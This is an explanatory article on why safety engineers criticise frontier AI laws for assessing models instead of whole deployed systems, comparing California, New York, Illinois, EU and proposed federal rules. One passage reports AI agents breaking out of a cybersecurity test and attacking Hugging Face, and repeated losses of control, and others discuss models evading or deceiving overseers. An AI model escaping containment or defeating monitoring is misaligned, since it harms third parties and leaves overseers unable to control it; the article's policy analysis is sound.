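# Safety engineers' critique of frontier AI laws: why they ask for hazard analysis of whole systems

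## What do safety engineers mean by a hazard, a system and safety?

Frontier AI laws are the rules that some governments now apply to companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of these laws require a company to assess its model's dangerous abilities and publish how it manages them. Many engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants and other hazardous systems object that safety is a property of a whole system in operation, including its people and procedures, so assessing a model alone cannot establish safety. Part of the disagreement is over terms, because safety engineers give "hazard", "system" and "safety" fixed meanings that the AI field does not always share.

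Those meanings come from system safety, a field that American aerospace engineers began in the 1950s for military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its best-known living author is Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who took up the subject after an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned her about a torpedo project and a problem he called "software safety". *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives most of the definitions that follow.

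### From the model to the hazard

An AI model is the trained component by itself, such as the large language model that produces a chat assistant's text. A deployed system is the model together with the software, tools, people, procedures and organisation through which it acts in a particular use. If a pharmacy uses a chat assistant to draft replies to patients, the deployed system includes the app, the patient records the assistant can read, the pharmacist who approves each draft, the rule for when she must check a dose, and the employer who decides how many drafts she must review an hour.

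People already disagree about where a system's boundary lies. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology responds to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts produced ahead of a February 2025 summit in Paris. Dobbe objects that the report's glossary counts interfaces and content filters as parts of a system but leaves out the user. By that definition, the hurried pharmacist is outside the system, and so is any remedy that concerns her, such as training or a lower quota.

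A loss is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable. Leveson includes harm to people, such as a patient poisoned by an overdose, as well as property damage, pollution, lost money or information, and failed missions. Stakeholders decide which losses to list for their system. For one spacecraft bound for an icy moon of an outer planet, the list included the death or mutation of any organisms there through contact with microbes from Earth.

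A hazard is a state of the system that, in the worst conditions around it, leads to a loss. Leveson writes the relation as a sum:

hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

In the pharmacy, one hazard is a patient who has instructions for a dose above the safe limit. The patient or a relative may notice the mistake, but the pharmacy doesn't control whether they do. Leveson's usage is narrower than the everyday one. For her, the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to a mountain, whereas people in aviation often call the mountain itself a hazard. She also excludes any state that the system has to enter to do its job. Every aircraft in the air could crash, but aircraft have to fly, so calling flight a hazard wouldn't help a designer of air traffic control. Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are in a hazardous state, because nobody needs them to be that close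 and a designer can try to prevent it.

The same object can bring different hazards in different surroundings. Leveson's example is an automatic door. Considered alone, its hazard is closing on somebody. In a building, it could also fail to let people out in a fire. On a train, it could also open between stations, a hazard that studying the door alone could not reveal. Critics of frontier AI laws think a language model's hazards depend on its surroundings in much the same way.

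A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to avoid a hazard. On the train, the doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform. Constraints can conflict, as this one does with the rule that the doors must open wherever the train is during an evacuation. Much of safety engineering consists of resolving such conflicts before an emergency occurs.

Any system is part of a larger one, so somebody has to choose where the analysis stops. Leveson advises drawing the boundary around whatever the designer can control. The designers of a chemical plant cannot control the wind or the growth of the town next door, so their hazard is an uncontrolled release of toxic chemicals, not the deaths that might follow. She adds that somebody should also analyse the larger system, which includes zoning and emergency services. A company that sells one AI model to thousands of firms controls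 few of the conditions of its use, which is a reason to extend the analysis beyond the company and also a reason not to hold it accountable for everything.

The last of the basic terms is assurance, justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the Californian research institute SRI, specialise in it. Their 2024 paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, asks for good reasons to believe that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely, at a stated rate such as once in a million demands. Unlike a passenger who trusts a lift because it has never fallen, an inspector has assurance, based on the cable's rated load, a brake that grips if the cable breaks, and a record of tests.

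### Why a reliable part can belong to an unsafe system

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety, in Leveson's definition, is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned events that bring an unacceptable loss. A reliable system can still be unsafe. A chemical plant, for example, can reliably make its product for years while leaking poison into its surroundings. Increasing reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse.

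A part can also fail without hurting anyone. On old railways, a cable held up the signal arm, and weights dropped the arm to "stop" if the cable broke. A failure delayed trains but did not endanger them. Dobbe gives a modern example, AI weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews receive live measurements and are trained for sudden changes, so a bad forecast usually leads to extra expense rather than deaths.

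Leveson's main illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999 and lost on arrival that December. The lander was to descend by parachute and then on its engines, which had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the craft over. Sensors in the landing legs therefore reported contact with the ground, and the software cut the engines. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. Engineers knew of this noise and regarded it as normal, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the programmers knew only that such a signal meant a landing. The software registered the noise as touchdown and shut the engines down once the craft was about 40 metres up. The lander hit the surface at about 22 metres per second.

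In Leveson's view, neither the legs nor the software failed, since each met its requirements. The accident resulted from an interaction between them that the system's designers had not taken into account. She calls this a component interaction accident, and she thinks such accidents are becoming more common as more systems come to rely on software.

*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) supports most of this account. It was written by a board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA. The lander sent back no data during its descent, so the board could not exclude other causes, although it had little doubt about this one. SpaceNews published NASA's announcement of an outside review that reached the same conclusion with the same caveat. The board also wrote that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". This is hard to reconcile with the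 claim that nothing failed unless, like Leveson, one distinguishes what engineers intend from what they write down. Bloomfield and Rushby count departures from implicitly expected behaviour as failures too, so by their definition the software failed. The practical lesson is the same under either definition, because a second computer running the same program would also have crashed the lander.

After the loss of a sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL gathered more than 50 senior engineers to look for anything that might go wrong with the landing. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the events that could produce it. Leveson regards fault trees as inadequate for safety if they concentrate on component failures, but this one did list a premature touchdown signal. The engineers did not pursue it because Lockheed Martin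 Astronautics, the contractor, had given them a description of the software and its testing that left them with no concerns. An older technique had therefore found the danger, but people accepted a wrong assurance about it. This counts against any claim that the older tools cannot find such dangers, though it supports Leveson's larger point that an analysis has to cover the organisation as well as the machine.

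### From chains of failures to loss of control

Every method of preventing accidents is based on a theory of why they happen. The traditional theory is that an accident is a chain of events, usually failures, each of which causes the next. For example, moisture corrodes the wall of a tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit somebody. Engineers prevent accidents by breaking the chain. They can coat the steel, make it thicker, fit a diaphragm that gives way before the tank does, or put up a screen to catch the fragments. Leveson agrees that this works well for simple physical failures.

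She objects that somebody has to decide where the chain begins, and often picks a convenient point. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables, and the pilot landed the aircraft only because he had taught himself to steer with the engines. Federal investigators, and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage, recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had shut the door and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a fully loaded Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. The baggage handler was a link in the chain, but nothing in the facts made him a better starting point than the design of the door and the floor.

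Leveson's alternative is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It starts from constraints instead of events, and in this model accidents happen when the controls on a system do not enforce its safety constraints. A control can be a physical barrier, a computer, an operator, a manager's rules, an inspectorate or a law. Leveson arranges the active controllers in a hierarchy, in which each level directs the one below and receives feedback from it. The control structure is the map of who directs what, and on what information.

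A thermostat is a simple controller. It has a goal (the set temperature), a way to act (switching the heating on or off), feedback from a sensor, and a record of how warm the room is. Leveson calls this record a process model, meaning the controller's picture of whatever it controls, not an AI model. A thermostat's process model is a single number, a pilot's is far more detailed, and the head of an oil company needs one that covers the state of all its refineries. When the process model no longer matches the facts, the controller may give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or continue too long. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis Leveson built on STAMP, is meant to find these unsafe control actions in advance.

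The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987 fits the scheme closely. The crewman responsible for closing the bow doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no light there to show whether they were open, so he assumed they were shut and sailed. The sea flooded the undivided car deck, and 193 people died. An analyst tracing a chain of events would start with the sleeping crewman, whereas one using STAMP would ask why the captain had no feedback, and why the people who planned the ship, the berth and the timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another.

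On this view, problems at several levels contributed to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The software had the wrong information about where the craft was. At the management level, JPL's board found that the project had to deliver a lander for about half the cost of an earlier one, Mars Pathfinder, and relied on a small JPL team and the contractor's own management. JPL's line managers could see almost none of the work, so they had little chance to correct any mistaken beliefs of their own.

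Analysts using STAMP still examine component failures, but they also examine why the controls that should have prevented or contained those failures did not. A drawback of this breadth is that if every accident is by definition a case of inadequate control, no accident could count against the theory. Its value therefore depends on whether analysts who use it find dangers that others miss.

### Who the critics are

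The engineers who bring these ideas to AI law do not all take the same approach. Dobbe follows Leveson most closely. He thinks the AI debate mistakes the reliability of models for safety. His example is face recognition, which becomes more dangerous as it becomes more accurate if the people using it mean to persecute a group. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and for many safety-critical uses he prefers simpler tools that engineers can analyse.

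Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that many disasters come from unforeseen interactions among parts that work correctly, that analysts often draw the system boundary too narrowly, and that STPA helps to correct this. But they consider present-day AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure itself, and they focus mostly on containing it. They would surround the AI with simpler components that check its behaviour as it runs, so that the whole system can be safe even if people have little trust in the model. This would allow AI in places where Dobbe would rather not use it.

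John McDermid and Heidy Khlaaf also come up often in the debate. McDermid leads a group at the University of York that has long worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that is critical of the large AI companies.

The critics disagree about safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby, who call them assurance cases, treat them as the normal way to justify confidence in a dangerous system. Leveson distrusts them because, she writes, engineers too often start from the belief that the system is safe and collect evidence for it, when they should be trying to show that it is unsafe. She objects mostly to arguments that engineers write once the design is finished. If a search for hazards has shaped the design from the start, she thinks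 the safety case takes little more than gathering existing documents.

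## What do frontier AI laws require developers to do?

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws with detailed duties for developers, and the European Union (EU) had its own rules for the largest models. All four have much the same central requirement, that a developer write down its own safety policy and show it to the public or a regulator. Connecticut had a narrower law about internal risk reports and whistleblowers. Congress had passed no frontier AI law, though a bill much like the state laws had been pending since July.

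### How companies' own policies became the core duty

In 2023 OpenAI openly favoured a stricter approach, licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Under a licensing scheme, a government would decide whether a model was safe enough. Meanwhile, companies began to write their own safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer chooses capability thresholds for its models, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Twenty leading companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, a voluntary promise to publish such frameworks.

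California's first attempt, SB 1047, was tougher. It would have put duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned a study. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills by then put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

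The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which Newsom signed that September, followed this approach. Legislators wrote in its opening findings that the major developers already published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough. SB 53 made publishing a framework mandatory. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability that can be monitored and enforced. New York and Illinois followed California, and the EU's Code of Practice also centres on a framework. All nine texts that CSIS compared require developers to have a framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish at least part of the framework.

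*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains that regulating early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Supporters of disclosure laws argue that they address this dilemma by giving officials evidence for later rules and leaving the design of safeguards to the companies, which have much of the expertise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

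The drawback is that a court measures compliance against a text the company wrote. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments, or worked around them, within the past two years. SB 53 would not prevent that, because a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

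### What California's law contains

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The section on fines mentions only large developers.

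The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines closely. A model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
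- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), incident response, internal governance, and the risks of the company's own use of its models. The company has to describe its "approach" to each topic, so it could apparently satisfy the clause on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom hires any. However, it must keep any promises it publishes.

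A large developer must publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified model. The report lists the model's intended uses and general restrictions, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

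Under SB 53, no official routinely inspects a company's work. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who work on safety risks if they report dangers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also notes that Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough". The legislature did not settle how much detail a framework needs. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices California still faces, along with which companies to cover and how officials should sort incident reports.

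### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It uses California's main thresholds and requires a similar framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An early version required outside evaluations, but legislators dropped this after fierce opposition, and the final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the law.

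Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the law as based on those of California and New York. It goes further than those laws by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie calls these compliance audits in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Such an audit is useful for establishing that a company did what it promised, but a company can comply fully with a weak promise.

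The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. On paper, the Act's duty is stronger than California's because it requires developers to mitigate risks, not just to have a policy for doing so.

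A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail and gives developers a recognised way to show compliance. Those that don't follow it must show compliance another way. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory writes a framework and then, for each model, a report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin the developer has allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It is the closest thing to a safety case that these laws require, although it covers a model rather than a stated use in a stated setting.

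Signatories also have to bring in independent evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSIS concluded that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

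### Pending changes in Washington and Sacramento

The federal bill began as part of a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that draft with the state laws. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier provisions separately as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act.

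The bill has three tiers. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework, register with the federal government and undergo a yearly independent audit. The largest, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension would last 45 days, and one under a final order 90 days. In exchange, the bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports,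 including those in California, New York and Illinois.

None of the congressional proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's summary. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that promotes work on AI risk, argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but, at present levels of concern, not enough votes to override a presidential veto.

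Until Congress acts, federal oversight is mostly voluntary. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies may give the government early access to models. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI's blueprint would write existing and pending state laws into federal law. Senator Maria Cantwell has offered another framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) supports a federal statute only if it replaces the patchwork of state rules.

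California may move sooner. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards, independent experts would check companies throughout training and use, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had already signed two bills that prepare for this. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The recommendations are not law, and Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that an ordinary statute passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

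The table leaves out these California proposals and compares the four laws with the FRONTIER bill.

| Law or bill | Who has duties | Risks named | What the developer writes | Who checks | After a change or an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattack, and evasion of control, if they cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion damage | Framework; report on each model; summaries of internal-use risk | No routine checker; attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Changed framework published within 30 days; incident report in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
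| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | As in California | Weapons, serious crime with little human control, cyberattacks; high casualty or damage thresholds | Framework; model information, including any use of outside evaluators | State oversight office; attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Framework updates; incident report in 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted mid-2026 | Developers of large frontier models, on the California and New York pattern | Weapons, serious crime with little human control, cyberattacks; high casualty or damage thresholds | Framework | Independent auditor every year from 2028 | Framework updates; incident reports to the state |
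| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, duties since August 2025 | Developers above 10^25 operations, or by designation | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks | Framework; model report that justifies the remaining risk | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Model report updated when its reasoning weakens; incident report in 2 to 15 days, by severity |
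| US FRONTIER bill, not enacted | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Catastrophic risk, at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion damage | Transparency reports; framework for the upper two tiers | Yearly auditor; licensed verifier for the top tier; Commerce Department | Incident report in 72 hours; possible suspension of the model |

### Where the laws reach beyond the model

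These laws cover more than the model. When a developer lets its own model write and run code inside the company, the developer is also the operator, and the model, the engineers, the permissions and the monitoring together form a deployed system. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk in such internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Rules on model weights apply to the company's computers and staff, and rules on governance apply to its management, which Leveson would place in the control structure. Illinois's auditors will also check the company's conduct.

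Incident reports give the state feedback from the process, which Leveson's theory treats as essential for those who control it. But SB 53's definitions exclude many incidents. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that act with little human direction, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Under SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can also qualify, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, developers would usually not have to report an escape that injured nobody.

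California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, general statutes that long predate SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators and had made 27 of them public. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. Newsom's advisers would require developers to report any loss of control, within two days in most cases.

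The EU's Code goes furthest in addressing the systems around a model. Its drafters accepted that it binds developers of models, not systems, but they asked signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others may build the model into and how much computing power it may have in use. Signatories must also update their reports if the way people use the model, or the systems they build it into, changes materially. SB 53 has no such rule. It requires a new transparency report only when a model is new or substantially modified, so a developer need not publish one when customers connect an existing model to a hospital's prescribing software.

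### What none of them requires

No frontier law requires a hazard analysis of a deployed system. California's assessment starts from the model's capabilities, a method that many safety engineers reject, and then considers safeguards. Leveson's hazard analysis starts from losses and works back through everything that could cause them. This difference affects which accidents the law covers. Suppose a national pharmacy chain uses a frontier model to draft replies to patients, its pharmacists approve the drafts in a hurry, and 60 people die of wrong doses in one episode. The death toll passes California's threshold, but the accident does not fit the definition of a catastrophic risk, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit anything like murder or theft, or evade anyone's control. The definition also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, unless the model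 contributed materially.

Operators have no duties under the state frontier laws either. If the pharmacy chain raised its pharmacists' hourly quota, it would break neither SB 53 nor RAISE, although pharmacy regulation and ordinary liability would still apply. In the American Enterprise Institute paper *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that developers cannot manage that risk alone. This is close to the engineers' position, although Howell does not draw on system safety.

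The third gap, ARI argues, is that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is largely right about the American laws but too strong for the EU, where the law itself requires developers to mitigate systemic risk and the Code requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The EU is also the main exception to the first two gaps. A different part of the AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems based on their use, not on computing power. These include AI that screens job applicants, helps run critical infrastructure, or serves as a safety component of certain regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They must also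 design the system so that people can oversee it.

The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. A firm that uses a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's duties. Critics who say that AI law covers only the model overlook these requirements on deployed systems.

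The EU AI Act's high-risk duties still fall short of what the engineers want. They do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them. For many uses, the provider checks its own work. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, contrasts this self-declaration with the independent assessment in the Great American AI Act draft. The EU Act also limits the risk management process to risks that the provider can reduce through design, development or technical information. This excludes risks from an employer's staffing levels or hourly quotas, which the provider does not control. The deployer has a general duty to support the people who oversee the system, but it does not have to analyse how such decisions could lead to harm. When a frontier model is used for a purpose that is not on the high-risk list, its developer must follow the EU's model rules, but nobody has to carry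 out even the high-risk version of the analysis.

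## Why do safety engineers say that testing a model cannot show a system is safe?

Frontier AI laws rely heavily on what developers learn by testing their own models. Safety engineers argue that these tests, however careful, cannot show that a system is safe. Their argument has five steps: harm depends on how a model is used; hazards can arise from interactions between parts that each work correctly; designers have to build safety into the whole system; no practical amount of testing gives enough confidence; and a component that nobody understands needs a check from outside. Different authors defend different steps, and some steps are stronger than others.

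### The same machine in two buildings

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move without warning, so its designers would limit the force it can use on contact. In the factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff. The best protection there may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance. A laboratory test could measure the strength of the robot's grip, but how dangerous that grip is depends on the person being held.

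One of the three, who all work at the University of York, also advised on a case closer to an AI developer's position, a flat electric motor for cars. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets engineers analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. But a carmaker might fit one of these motors to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one motor or two. The effects of a failure differ between these layouts. If a single wheel's motor cuts out, the car may pull to one side, whereas a car with one motor on the axle loses power. The analysts had to cover every layout, which the authors say is more complex than analysing one actual design.

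A language model has many more possible uses than a motor. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements, and that nobody assesses a "generic" vehicle. She thinks the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable until somebody states its operating envelope, the conditions under which its safety has been argued. Engineers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather a car can handle, because a car that is safe on a clear motorway may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf wants AI companies to specify the application, the people involved and their roles, how information enters and leaves the system, and the groups it might harm. A model sold for many purposes would need a separate risk assessment for each.

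This step is sound for harm that arises from use. But the motor example shows that analysing a part without its context is laborious, not that it is impossible. A supplier can state its assumptions, and the carmaker can check whether they hold. The setting also matters less for some dangers, such as a model's ability to help somebody make a weapon, because they are present wherever the model is used.

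### When every part does its job

As the Mars Polar Lander showed, parts that meet their specifications can still cause an accident together. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make the sweeping claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute all such accidents to requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. Their example is the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor, a possibility the designers had not dealt with. A part did fail in these crashes, but more testing against the same requirements would not have exposed the gap in them.

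In Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car, one requirement might be that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a stated limit. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still cause a collision.

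She makes the same objection to "alignment", the effort to make an AI model's goals and behaviour match human values. In her view, alignment is a requirement, like getting into the correct lane, whereas safety concerns the harm a system may do while it meets its requirements. For example, at the pharmacy that uses a chat assistant to draft replies to patients, the records hold the weight a patient gave at her last visit, the assistant calculates the right dose for that weight, and the pharmacist confirms that the dose matches the record. If the patient has since lost a third of her weight, she may receive an overdose even though the records, the assistant and the pharmacist have all done what the pharmacy asked, and even if the assistant would get full marks on every test of dose calculation.

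A developer could reply that a well-aligned assistant would ask for the patient's current weight. Khlaaf answers that even if the designers intend to avoid harm, there will still be hazards nobody has thought of, so somebody has to look for them. Perfect test scores would therefore not be enough. Model errors still matter, because present-day models make plenty of plain mistakes, and testing the model is a good way to find them.

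### Starting from the setting

Dobbe concludes that designers should first decide what must not happen in the setting where people will use a system, and then work out what each part, including the model, has to do to prevent it. Developers of general-purpose models work in the opposite order. They train a model, then use human feedback and filters to make its outputs more acceptable. Dobbe accepts that this can make a model more reliable, but argues that it cannot support a claim of safety, because safety goals only make sense for a particular system.

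Dobbe attributes the difficulty to what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. An engineer who builds a bridge is limited by the strength of steel. Software has no such physical limit, so designers keep adding functions, and when something goes wrong they often add another layer of code because that is cheaper than rethinking the design. Eventually the limit is how much people can understand. Leveson says the worst problems come when no one has a clear idea of what the software should do, or of what it must never do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because even its developers cannot explain its inner workings. Companies that build products on somebody else's model know even less. AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece that quotes Dobbe, complains that developers don't let these companies look inside.

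Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply the same reasoning to evidence. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, not because test aircraft didn't crash. Bird-strike tests on propellers are one step among many. They object that much research on safety cases for AI starts with a finished model and justifies its release on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. They would start before training, when managers could still ask, for example, whether a new kind of model will perform better but make its reasoning harder to see.

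Dobbe's recommendation goes further than his argument supports. Even if safety cannot come from the model alone, a general-purpose model could still be suitable for safety-critical work if the rest of the system limits what it can do. The pharmacy, for example, could let the assistant draft replies but give it no means of sending them. Work on the model can also make every system that uses it safer, and Feakins and colleagues themselves suggest changing a model's training to limit what it can do with chemical or biological weapons. Dobbe is more convincing when he says that somebody has to decide what the model is for before anyone can decide whether it is good enough.

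### How many clean tests would be enough?

The fourth step is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that a system fails with the same probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a run with no failures, a tester wants to know how large *p* could still be. By convention, the tester rules out any value that would have made such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest remaining value solves

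(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

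| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Hours of work if a person takes one minute to judge each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 |
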